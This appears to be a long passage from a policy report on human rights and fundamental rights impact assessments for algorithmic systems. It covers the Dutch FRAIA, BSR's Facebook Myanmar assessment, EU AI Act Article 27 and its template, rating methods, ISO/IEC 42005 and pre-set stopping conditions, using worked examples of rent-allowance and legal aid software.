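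Even after it enters into force, the Convention may have little effect on private employers. Countries can either apply its obligations to private companies or address the risks they pose through "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed in May 2025, according to Overheid.nl.

The Guiding Principles have also influenced EU law. Mantelero's (2026) guide for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, treats them as one source of the assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act.

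### The Dutch method of discussion

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) relies more on discussion than on grades. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry and published it in 2021. In January of that year, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of algorithmic risk scoring.

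FRAIA brings together people such as the project leader, a data scientist, a lawyer and the staff who will use the system. They discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the output, and they record their answers and reasons. In the benefits case, the data scientist might describe a flag as a prompt for further checks, and a caseworker might reply that nobody has time to check. One person filling in a form alone would probably miss this problem.

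The fourth part covers fundamental rights in seven steps. The team identifies the rights affected, looks for specific laws and judges how serious the interference would be. It then considers the aim, whether the algorithm would achieve it, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the aim justifies the interference. The last step weighs benefits against harms, as European courts do when they decide whether a government may restrict a right such as privacy. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no such weighing. For the others, even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, the government must still justify the burden on the people who bear it and show that no milder option would work.

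Discussion also has weaknesses. Junior staff may not contradict a manager, an agency can complete the exercise without involving any claimants, and the written record is harder to compare across agencies than Canada's scores. But for a school or hospital that wants to find unexpected problems before buying a system, a few hours of structured argument between departments is probably a better use of time than a longer questionnaire.

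### Facebook in Myanmar

One of the best-known corporate assessments, of Facebook in Myanmar, was done after the harm had occurred. In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hate speech against them had spread widely on Facebook, which was effectively the internet for many people in the country. In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a determining role.

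Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that works for companies. BSR did the work between May and September 2018, using the Guiding Principles, and interviewed about 60 people in or connected with Myanmar. It found that Facebook had become a useful platform for people seeking to incite violence. It recommended that the company adopt a company-wide human rights policy, enforce its content rules better, preserve data that could serve as evidence of abuses, and prepare for Myanmar's 2020 election.

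Facebook published the full report on 5 November 2018 and accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. It adopted a human rights policy in March 2021. Other measures are harder to credit to BSR, because Facebook had removed the army chief's account in August 2018 and was already hiring more Burmese-speaking reviewers before the report came out. It also said it was preserving data for investigators, but in 2020 it opposed The Gambia's request in a US court for material for its genocide case against Myanmar.

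Under principle 18, a company should assess human rights before entering a market or launching a product. Facebook had evidence of the danger by July 2014, when a false rape accusation that spread on the platform helped set off deadly riots in Mandalay. An assessment that year could have revealed that the company had too few people able to read Burmese posts, though it might not have predicted a campaign on the scale of the one in 2017. Kernell and Veiberg later gave a similar example of contributing to harm, in which a platform leaves content unmoderated before an election in a country with known ethnic tensions.

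Assessors of a new product have no past harm to study. In a contribution to the Danish guidance, Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR suggests that they imagine a plausible future development, trace its direct and indirect effects, and compare these with a list of rights. Assessors cannot use this exercise to determine how likely the development is, but they can identify additional harms while the company can still prevent them.

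The Myanmar report is also reasonable evidence that a paid assessor can criticise its client in public. However, UN investigators and local activists had already made the central criticism, so the report did little further damage to Facebook's reputation. Making a new criticism before a profitable launch would be a harder test of independence.

### Are rights too vague to score?

Critics can fairly object that rights such as privacy and education cannot be measured in units, and that letter grades make opinions look like measurements. Kernell and Veiberg's scope grades depend heavily on how the assessor divides people into groups. In one of their examples, a harm reaches 0.1% of a platform's users but 25% of a religious minority. The smaller figure falls below the 5% threshold for a C, while the larger one gets a B. They recommend using the larger figure, but an assessor who does not count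 the minority separately would miss it. Kernell and Veiberg also give no formula for combining the three grades.

They reply that severity is relative and that no universal threshold exists. An assessor only has to decide which of a project's harms to address first, which is easier than measuring each one. Most people could agree that losing a home is worse than receiving a confusing letter without agreeing on a number for either. Cost-benefit analysis is no more exact, since changing the price assigned to wrongly cutting off someone's benefits reversed the result in the benefits example.

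That reply works better for ranking harms within a project than for comparing projects or setting a legal threshold. Assessors may also disagree over close cases, so two of them could grade the same harms separately and publish their differences. If one gives wrongful cut-offs an A for irremediability and the other a C, they probably made different assumptions about how quickly appeals work, which the agency can check.

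The views of the people affected are also not enough to determine the grade. Kernell and Veiberg point out that users may believe a platform has suppressed their posts when it hasn't, or may feel safe because they don't know that its anonymisation is faulty. Consultation is still the best way to learn how a harm would affect someone's life, but establishing whether the harm is happening often requires technical evidence.

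### When the company chooses the assessor

A company that commissions an assessment usually picks the assessor, pays the fee and sets the questions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its effects in India. In 2022 Meta published only a short summary, according to which the assessors had reached no conclusion on allegations of bias in content moderation. Human rights groups had pressed for the full report, and without it readers could not judge how thorough the work had been.

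The Guiding Principles allow this arrangement. Companies may use their own experts, outside experts or both, and independent verification of their reports is optional. Company staff also helped shape Kernell and Veiberg's guidance, whose reviewers included people from Facebook, Google, Microsoft, BSR, the UN human rights office and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19.

The company can be involved in an assessment without controlling the choice of assessor or the scope. Assessors benefit from access to the company because its engineers understand the product, and an outsider without internal data may miss the most important problems. Managers may also be more willing to act on findings from an assessor they trust. A regulator or a panel that includes affected groups could choose the assessor from several qualified firms, and the company could still pay.

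Smaller organisations can't always afford that. A school or a medium-sized employer could at least publish the questions it gave the assessor, the data it withheld and its reply to each recommendation. If applicants had complained about biased rankings, readers could then check whether the assessor had been asked to examine discrimination.

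## The fundamental rights impact assessment in EU law

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a version of human rights impact assessment, before they first use a high-risk system. The FRIA covers the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, education, social assistance, the protection of personal data and access to a court.

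Suppose a city receives 8,000 applications a year for a rent allowance. It plans to buy software that reads applicants' income documents and recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker, who makes the decision. In a trial on 2,000 past applications, the software recommended refusing 60 people who were entitled to the allowance. Thirty-six of them were among the 200 applicants whose documents came from abroad. The Act classes software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the city needs a FRIA.

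### Who must carry one out

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 27 as it stands after the July 2026 amendment. The duty covers the uses listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, and it binds three groups of deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, such as city councils, state schools and public hospitals
- private organisations that provide public services
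- any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

Most private employers are therefore exempt from the duty, as is AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. The Act doesn't define "public service". Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, give education, health care, social services and housing as examples, so a private school or clinic may well need a FRIA.

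*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this scope as too limited. It protects a bank's customers but not a company's job applicants. People can't apply to another city for a rent allowance, which is a reason to start with public bodies, but that doesn't explain why customers and job applicants are treated differently.

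### The six required elements

The first paragraph of Article 27 lists what the assessment must contain. The city's answers might begin like this:

| Required element | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | The software reads documents on arrival, and a caseworker sees its recommendation before opening the file |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years, on about 8,000 applications a year |
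| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their households, especially people with foreign income documents |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | A wrong refusal that leads to rent arrears and possibly eviction |
| (e) How the deployer will implement human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Which caseworkers can overrule the software, and how long they have for each file |
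| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Emergency payments, a complaints route and a named manager who can switch the software off |

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) calls element (d) the crucial provision. It recommends a "what-if" analysis, in which the assessor divides a general scenario into more specific ones. For example, "the software gets an application wrong" is too general to assess, but the city can test for and prevent a case in which the software can't read a Romanian payslip and treats the income as undeclared, and a caseworker with forty files to clear accepts the refusal.

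Surprisingly, the list omits the system's expected benefits, the alternatives to it, the severity of each risk and the decision whether to go ahead. Element (f) concerns what happens after a risk has materialised, and human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. The city could complete all six elements by explaining how it will compensate wrongly refused applicants, without doing much to reduce wrongful refusals. That would be a poor reading of a duty to assess the impact on rights, but a busy official could easily adopt it.

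### Reuse, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. This is sensible for facts about the product. For example, if a system handles foreign payslips poorly, each city that uses it doesn't need to establish this separately.

Reusing an earlier assessment works less well for facts about the population. In the trial, the software wrongly recommended refusal for 18% of applicants with foreign documents and 1.3% of everyone else, or 3% overall. In a city where 40% of applicants have foreign documents, software with the same error rates would wrongly recommend refusal for 8% of all applicants. That city could reuse the first city's description of the software, but not its conclusion about the risk.

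A deployer must update its information when it considers that one of the six elements has changed. For example, if the rent office began using the software for renewals as well as new applications, it would have to revise at least elements (a) to (c). But Article 27 sets no schedule for reviews, so an organisation that never checks its assessment may never notice that it is out of date.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and send it the completed official template. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system onto the market without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 sets no waiting period, and the authority does not have to approve the assessment or reply, so the city could start using the software the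 day after it sends its notification.

### What the provider has already assessed

By then the provider should have completed the conformity assessment required before it sells the system. It must also run a risk management process that covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) describes the impact on fundamental rights as a key component of both the conformity assessment and the Article 27 assessment. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that a draft technical standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, also covers risks to fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people.

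The provider assesses a product for all its buyers, whereas the deployer assesses one use of it on particular people. The vendor in the rent example can measure how often the software misreads a payslip, but it can't know that the city gives caseworkers ten minutes for each file, or that local landlords start eviction proceedings after two missed payments. The city's FRIA should start from the vendor's findings, particularly any warning that the vendor tested the software only on documents in certain languages.

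The provider of benefits software can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The city may therefore be the first organisation to examine the software without profiting from its sale. The city isn't entirely disinterested, though, because it hopes to save money by using the software.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A city that set up an ordinary office chatbot to judge rent applications would therefore take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, on top of the FRIA.

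### The November 2026 template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete, along with a draft explanatory notice. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office developed the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions are organised around the six elements. The notice explains which deployers need a FRIA, when they should do it and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

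Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Article 27 describes it as a way to help them comply, but also requires them to submit the completed template with their notification. The Commission plans to offer the template as an automated tool on its AI Act information website.

A common form will help authorities compare assessments and see what is missing. It may also repeat the gaps in the list of six elements, because many deployers will answer only what the form asks. The Commission could reduce this problem without new legislation by adding questions to the form. A question about how severe each risk is, and how the deployer judged this, would fit under element (d). A question about alternatives to the system would be harder to place, although the city's answer to it might be more useful than several of its compulsory answers.

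The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers who will be subject to the duty to test it on one of their own systems, and they had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many volunteered, the AI Office may choose among them to balance sectors, sizes and countries.

Such tests are valuable because many practitioners in Schnitzer's study misunderstood the Act's categories. They would reveal more if two teams in the same organisation completed the form separately for the same system. If the teams disagreed about who was at risk, the AI Office would know which question to rewrite.

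### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for judging them. Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, provides one in the guide for EU-funded researchers that he prepared for the Commission's research department in May 2026. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights.

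The assessor first identifies the rights that the system could affect, and the guide gives examples from 35 articles of the Charter. For each right, the assessor then considers four factors:

1. **Probability:** how likely the harm is.
2. **Exposure:** how many people it could reach.
3. **Gravity:** how bad it would be for them.
4. **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

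The first two factors give the likelihood of harm, and the last two give its severity. Likelihood and severity together determine the overall level for that right. After choosing safeguards, the assessor rates the right again to find the residual risk.

Unlike Kernell and Veiberg's guidance, Mantelero's method counts the number of people affected as part of likelihood instead of severity, and considers likelihood for every right. Anyone who has done ordinary risk management will find this more familiar. But a grave harm to a few people can get a modest overall rating because exposure is low, so an assessor should check the severity rating separately before accepting the overall one.

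The four risk levels are better left as words than converted to numbers, because their order is known but the distances between them are not. Numbering them 1 to 4 would imply that a very high risk to privacy is twice as bad as a medium one, and that two low risks add up to a medium one. Averaging the numbers would also let a small risk to one right hide a large risk to another, even though the city storing someone's data securely does not help them if they have lost their rent money.

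The guide offers advice, not official EU guidance. According to its footnotes, the research dates from the first half of 2024, before the Act's postponement, but the method doesn't depend on the dates. Under the guide's reviewer checklist, ethics panels should request a FRIA when a research proposal lacks one, so research teams may gain experience with the method before most cities do.

### Two rights in the rent allowance system

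The city's software most obviously threatens the right to social assistance, because a wrongly refused applicant loses money for rent. It also threatens the right to non-discrimination. A much higher error rate for people with foreign income documents, most of whom are migrants, could amount to indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

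Before the first rating, the city assumes that caseworkers will usually accept the software's recommendation. It then adopts three safeguards. The software can approve applications but can't recommend refusal, a caseworker decides every remaining application using the original documents, and anyone who appeals against a refusal receives provisional payments. The ratings below and the way they combine into an overall level are illustrative.

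| | Social assistance, before | Social assistance, after | Non-discrimination, before | Non-discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Exposure | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Gravity | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Effort | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Overall | High | Low | High | High |

For social assistance, initial exposure is low because the errors affect 3% of applicants, or 240 people a year. The city still rates the overall risk as high because an appeal takes months and an eviction in the meantime may be irreversible. The safeguards work well here, since any remaining wrong refusals will be caseworkers' own mistakes, as they are now, and the provisional payments limit the harm.

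For non-discrimination, the safeguards replace the harm of refusal with the harm of delay. In the trial, the software could immediately approve 1,360 of the 1,800 applicants with domestic documents, but only 40 of the 200 with foreign ones. Under the new design, 80% of applicants with foreign documents would wait for a caseworker, compared with 24% of the others. If the wait is six weeks, many of them will fall behind on rent while most other applicants get an answer the same day. A delay is less serious than a refusal, but it affects far more of the applicants with foreign documents.

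If the city converted the final ratings into numbers, it would get 1 for social assistance and 3 for non-discrimination. The average would be 2, or medium, which matches neither rating and might be low enough for a launch. With separate ratings, the city can see that it has more work to do on non-discrimination. It could set a ten-day limit for caseworkers' decisions and give them help with translation. The software would leave them about 2,400 files a year instead of 8,000, so the limit is realistic as long as the city doesn't also cut staff. These measures might lower the risk of discrimination to medium.

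A four-level scale is coarse, so the rating for non-discrimination stayed at "high" after the first safeguards, even though most people would prefer a delay to a refusal. The ratings also depend on judgment. The city rated an error rate of 18% as medium exposure, but another assessor might rate it as high. The written reasons matter more than the label because a reader who disagrees with the label can use them to find the source of the disagreement.

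### The Catalan data protection authority's tool

On 7 October 2026 the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) released free software for carrying out a FRIA. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes six steps. The user describes the system, selects the rights it affects, gives each right four ratings and enters safeguards. The tool then recalculates the residual risk and exports the result as a PDF or Word file. It runs on the user's computer without a remote connection, which helps organisations that can't upload confidential details.

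The tool follows a model that APDCAT presented in January 2025, after testing it on four real cases. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) is the guide to that model, and Croatia's data protection authority hosts a translation. Its authors come from three universities, a bank and a city council, so people who deploy such systems helped to design it. Mantelero led the Catalan working group and later wrote the guide for the Commission. The similarity between the two methods therefore reflects their common author and is not independent evidence that the method works.

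The software's main advantage for the rent office is that it takes staff through the same ratings for every right and makes them return to those ratings after choosing safeguards. It can't check whether the ratings are right, and APDCAT makes clear that the results depend on what the organisation enters. A user who dislikes the residual risk can change a rating until the result improves, much as a Canadian department can with its questionnaire. As a precaution, the office could have someone who wasn't involved in the purchase do the rating.

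A report from the Catalan tool won't replace the Commission's template when the city notifies the authority, but the city could use the tool to work out its answer to element (d) and copy the reasoning into the template.

### Can a data protection assessment do the job?

The city will also need a DPIA because it processes income data about thousands of people. Under the original AI Act, the FRIA was to complement the DPIA. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 so that, where a DPIA already meets a FRIA requirement, deployers can include the relevant parts of the DPIA in the FRIA or refer to them. The official template must leave room for such references where relevant.

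EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that deployers may claim the DPIA covers everything and refer to it without doing a full FRIA. DPIAs are often narrow in practice, and some harms come from automation itself or from data that isn't personal. Rijo reports that, in the Commission guide, Mantelero says assessors who consider other rights through a DPIA tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which obscures the system's effects on those rights.

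A conventional DPIA could miss the harm to people with foreign documents who are left waiting. The software might store each payslip securely, use it only for the rent allowance and correctly flag it as unreadable. The harm comes from what the city does next with the unread file.

DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments. It begins with questions that serve both, including whether the organisation could get the same results by less intrusive methods. The DPIA takes up 40 of the 64 pages, including 18 on data security, and the FRIA takes up 5. These page counts exaggerate the imbalance, because assessors reuse the FRIA's tables for each right and the Catalan model deliberately avoids long checklists. Even so, the FRIA comes after the security questions, near the end of the template, and officials may have little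 energy left by then to assess rights such as social assistance.

The amended wording doesn't permit the shortcut that EDRi fears. A deployer may borrow from a DPIA "when conducting" a FRIA, so it still has to conduct one, and it can borrow only what meets a requirement of Article 27. The city could reuse its description of the data and much of its account of who is affected, but it would have to write separately about evictions, waiting times and caseworkers' workload. The AI Office could help enforce this by requiring deployers to explain briefly, beside each reference, how the borrowed section answers the question.

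The DPIA is broader in one respect, because the GDPR requires an organisation to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it uses or their representatives, and Article 27 has no equivalent requirement. The Catalan template has a section for these views.

### Consultation, publication and the power to stop

One of CECU's main criticisms is the lack of a clear duty to consult. Under a recital, deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but this is only a suggestion. The adopted law does not include the six-week period for equality bodies and others to comment that Ferrigno and colleagues describe. That period was in the European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position.

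The main objection to a strict duty to consult is cost. A small town can't run a public consultation for every product, and a poorly attended meeting adds little. But a consultation can be simple. The rent office could interview ten past applicants and a few caseworkers in less than a week, and one of them would probably mention foreign payslips. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase process for going beyond the legal minimum. Requiring deployers either to consult or to record why they didn't would be a fair compromise.

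Article 27 also requires deployers to notify an authority of the assessment's results, but not to publish them. Public authorities must separately register their use of a listed system in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings, but private banks and insurers don't have to. All deployers of listed systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people about the system, but an applicant who knows that software was used to read her payslip still can't see what risks the city identified.

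Publishing a full assessment could expose trade secrets or help people cheat a fraud detector. Those risks justify removing certain passages, but Canada's experience suggests that governments can publish the rest. Outsiders who read only the city's own summary might not notice an omission like the one in Canada's visa assessment.

Without full publication, scrutiny of the assessments depends heavily on the authorities. Suppose 1,000 public bodies in a country each submit three assessments in the first year. If an official spends half a day on each, reading them would take 1,500 working days, or nearly seven people working full time for a year, before any investigation begins. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) calls for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. Since the amendment, equality bodies and similar organisations can request documents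 under the Act only through the market surveillance authority. The authority must respond without undue delay, and these bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. EDRi expects the indirect route to slow them down.

The most serious gap in Article 27 is that it does not require a deployer to abandon a project. Parliament's 2023 version would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate its risks. Under the adopted text, the city could rate the risk of discrimination as very high, notify the authority and go ahead.

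Other rules would make that decision reckless. The GDPR would still require the city to consult the data protection authority about a high residual risk. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Discrimination law applies whatever the FRIA concludes, and a document predicting the harm could be used against the city in court.

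These protections mostly depend on somebody acting after the system is in use. CECU gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, but that law had been in force since 2014. A duty not to launch systems with a very high risk would give organisations a strong reason to write "high" instead. Someone other than the deployer would therefore need to check the rating before launch, which Article 27 does not require.

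## What a complete assessment would require

Article 27 of the EU AI Act can't stop a launch by itself, and other instruments have different gaps, so an organisation that follows only one can miss a problem that another would have caught.

### Five instruments compared

The table covers Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), human rights impact assessment (HRIA) as companies practise it, the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the US government's memorandum M-25-21 and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005.

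| | Canada's AIA | HRIA practice | EU FRIA | US M-25-21 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The department that will use the system | The company, or a consultant it hires | The deployer | The federal agency | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| What it measures | Points for risk and for safeguards | Severity of harm to each right | Specific risks to the people affected | Benefits, costs, data quality and effects on rights | Benefits and harms to people, groups and society |
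| Is testing required? | Yes, for bias, under the same directive | No | No | Yes, before deployment | No, the standard is voluntary |
| Consultation | Optional, but earns points | Expected | Suggested in a recital | A way to give feedback | Recommended |
| Independent review | One or two experts from level II up | Optional | None before launch | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system | The organisation decides when it needs one |
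| Publication | Yes, before launch | A formal report if severe harm is possible | A summary, from public authorities only | An inventory of uses, but not the assessment | Where appropriate |
| Does a bad result stop deployment? | No, though ministers can refuse a level IV system | The company should act, but nothing compels it | No | No, if a named official accepts the risk | Only if the organisation sets such a limit |

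An organisation could assemble a fairly strong assessment from the best entries in the table, taking the duty to test from the United States, the ranking by severity from HRIA and publication before launch from Canada. The last row has little worth borrowing because, except for Canada's level IV systems, the organisation that wants the system also decides whether the findings are bad enough to abandon it.

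### ISO/IEC 42005

The newest of the five, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It covers how to run an assessment and what to record, including the system's data and models, the setting in which it will operate, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms.

The standard deals unusually well with misuse. ISO/IEC's final draft, from January 2025, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour" of the intended users. Suppose an organisation tells staff to treat a score as one factor among several, but on busy days they just follow it. This use is unintended but predictable, so the assessor should cover it.

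The draft also suggests a short assessment to find out whether a system needs the full one. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS's guide to the published version, organisations should set thresholds for sensitive uses and specify who signs off and when outside validation is needed.

All of this is advice, and the organisation chooses the thresholds. The draft lists "risk appetite" among the factors that can shape the process, so two companies could both follow the standard and reach opposite decisions about the same product. CMS notes that the standard does not require certification, so a vendor's statement that it follows ISO/IEC 42005 is not evidence that an outsider has checked its work. The 39-page text costs 181 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a vendor but may put off a tenants' group that wants to read the standard its landlord claims to have followed.

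### The elements of a complete assessment

Suppose a legal aid office receives 12,000 requests a year and can take on 3,000. It plans to buy a system that marks each request "urgent" or "can wait". About 1,200 of the requests are truly urgent, such as one from a tenant with an eviction hearing on Friday.

To make a defensible decision, the office needs real options, evidence about its own clients, a way to act on that evidence, and people outside the project who can catch its mistakes. Each element in the table meets one of these needs.

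| Element | In the legal aid office | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its alternatives, including no AI | Compare the system with a form that asks for any court date | The office buys software for a problem that a form would solve |
| Affected groups | List people who write in a second language or through a relative | A good average hides people nobody thought to count |
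| Local and subgroup tests | Run the system on the office's own closed files, group by group | The office relies on results from other people's requests |
| A test with human users | Give caseworkers some wrong labels and see whether they notice | The office counts on a human check that doesn't work |
| Harms ranked by severity | Put a missed eviction hearing above a slow reply | Staff spend their time on frequent nuisances |
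| Safeguards with named owners | Name the caseworker who rereads the "can wait" pile each day | Everyone assumes that somebody else is doing it |
| Stopping conditions fixed beforehand | Don't launch if the system misses more than 2% of urgent requests | The office sees the result first and then decides that it is acceptable |
| Independent review | Have a lawyer from another office rerun part of the test | The purchasing team's wishful thinking goes uncorrected |
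| Consultation | Interview ten past clients before signing the contract | The office overlooks harms that only clients know about |
| Publication | Put the assessment online before launch | Outsiders can object only after someone has been hurt |
| Events that reopen the assessment | Rerun the test when the vendor changes the model | The assessment describes a system that no longer exists |

Comparing a system with an alternative that doesn't use AI can change the case for buying it. If the system catches 97% of urgent requests and the form catches 90% without AI, the system adds seven percentage points, or 84 people a year, though the vendor will advertise the 97%. That improvement may well be worth paying for, and the office might do even better by using both. The office has to try the form before it can judge either option.

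Named owners matter because safeguards are easily forgotten once they are written down. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 privacy professionals, 11 of whom discussed checking whether anyone had put the agreed safeguards in place. Six of the 11 followed up, one had negotiated audit rights, and the other four could see little or nothing of the work or took no part in it.

### Stopping conditions

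A stopping condition is a result, written down before the test, at which the organisation will not launch the system or will switch it off. Writing it down beforehand is important because, by the time the results arrive, the organisation may have signed a contract and told its funders about the project, and a 4% miss rate can start to look tolerable. Medical researchers register their main outcome before a trial for much the same reason.

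The condition should also state how many cases the test needs. The office's limit is a 2% miss rate, and 30 urgent requests are too few to show that the system meets it. A system that misses 9.5% of urgent requests would still catch all 30 about one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). If the system catches all of 150 urgent requests, the same calculation puts its highest plausible miss rate at about 2%.

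If the office wants the same assurance for people who write in a second language, it needs another 150 urgent requests from them. If its files contain only 40, it has not met the condition for that group, and a person should read all of the group's requests until the office has more evidence. A system could also pass by marking every request urgent, so a further condition should cap the share of requests marked urgent at, say, 20%.

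The office should measure its current process before it sets the limit. If receptionists now miss 5% of urgent requests, rejecting a system that misses 3% helps nobody. The office's director could have the power to override the condition, provided the reasons are public.

Rismani and colleagues found that published measures of AI ethics seldom come with a limit, so organisations will usually have to choose their own. They could set one so loose that any product would pass. The independent reviewer should therefore approve the limit before anyone runs the test.

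Some professionals already stop projects even though no formal rule requires it. One of Wairimu's interviewees blocks an activity when its risks are too high, and another would halt a project if its overall risk was high. A third described projects that went ahead before the safeguards were finished, with the organisation temporarily accepting the remaining risk.

### Who reviews, who is consulted and who can read it

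Insiders should normally write the assessment, because they know how the office works when things go wrong. To find their mistakes, a reviewer needs the test cases and the system's outputs as well as the finished form. The reviewer would learn more from rerunning 50 of the office's test cases than from rereading its written answers. Twelve of Wairimu's 26 interviewees had no explicit criterion for a good assessment, and nine judged it partly by whether it was complete. One interviewee noted that it is hard to know whether the answers are accurate without testing them.

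A lawyer from another legal aid office would understand the work and have no stake in the purchase. But two offices that review each other's projects might go easy on one another. A regional body could prevent this by assigning reviewers, and could also keep a list of people with the technical skills that lawyers lack.

Organisations often drop consultation before any other part of an assessment. Twenty-one of the interviewees discussed involving the people whose data an organisation uses. Eleven said this rarely or never happened, and only five said they did it. The reasons for not consulting included expense, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in it. Six consulted an employee council, which is sensible for software used on staff, but such a council doesn't represent customers or applicants.

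The legal aid office should interview past clients, who know what happens when a reply takes a week and whether they would have mentioned a court date without being asked. It should then record what it changed in response to each point, or why it changed nothing, because without that record it could ignore what they said.

Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication, 10 said that organisations did not publish their assessments, and five reported publishing them. One interviewee worried that too much detail would help attackers. People also write less candidly when they expect a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read the result. Selbst made a similar point about companies' fear of lawsuits.

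The office could keep its early brainstorming private and publish the severe harms it identified, the stopping conditions, the test results and the reviewer's comments. The reviewer should see everything, including any harms the team dropped, and should confirm publicly that the reasons for dropping them were sound. This gives up some openness, but a candid assessment with a confidential annex is more useful than a bland one published in full.

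### When to reopen an assessment

ISO/IEC's draft gives a good list of events that should make an organisation consider reassessment, including changes in the law and in the system's purpose, users, data, performance or surroundings. It adds that the organisation should reassess before it makes the change.

That is difficult when the vendor makes the change. Many products run on a language model that the vendor hosts and can replace overnight. If the vendor replaces the model every three months and the office reviews its assessment once a year, clients will deal with three unassessed versions between reviews. The contract should let the office stay on a fixed version for a time and require notice of any replacement. The office can then run its 300 test cases through the new version and compare the results with its stopping conditions. This takes far less work than the original test because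 lawyers have already established the right answers.

Few organisations seem to work this way. Wairimu's interviewees mostly favoured a yearly review, but six said that nobody returned to the assessment once it was complete. One of them recommended a review every four or five months but found it hard to persuade clients, who considered the job done.

A serious incident should reopen an assessment immediately. From 2 December 2027, the EU duty to report serious incidents will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. An office that hears of an incident at another user of the same product should check whether it could also happen to its own clients.

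### The case for making assessments compulsory

An organisation can do all of this voluntarily. The argument for requiring it by law rests on four premises:

1. People can foresee at least some serious harms before a system is in use.
2. The people who carry out assessments can find those harms.
3. Organisations change or abandon systems because of what the assessors find.
4. Outsiders can tell whether an assessment is any good.

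The effects of the first three multiply. Suppose that a year's new systems would cause 100 serious harms, of which 70 are foreseeable. If assessors find 60% of those and organisations act on 40% of the findings, the duty prevents about 17 harms (70 × 0.6 × 0.4). If better questionnaires raised the share found to 90%, it would prevent about 25. If organisations instead acted on 80% of findings, it would prevent about 34. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better form may achieve less than a stronger duty to respond.

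Some harms are clearly foreseeable. In Allegheny County, the data-quality gap that later sent more white clients to the second survey was visible in the records beforehand. It is much less clear how many harms can be foreseen, because the studies of assessors below did not compare predictions with what later happened. A researcher could do this with Canada's published assessments by waiting two years and calculating what share of the complaints about each system its assessors had predicted. If the share were tiny, the money would be better spent on monitoring and compensation after launch.

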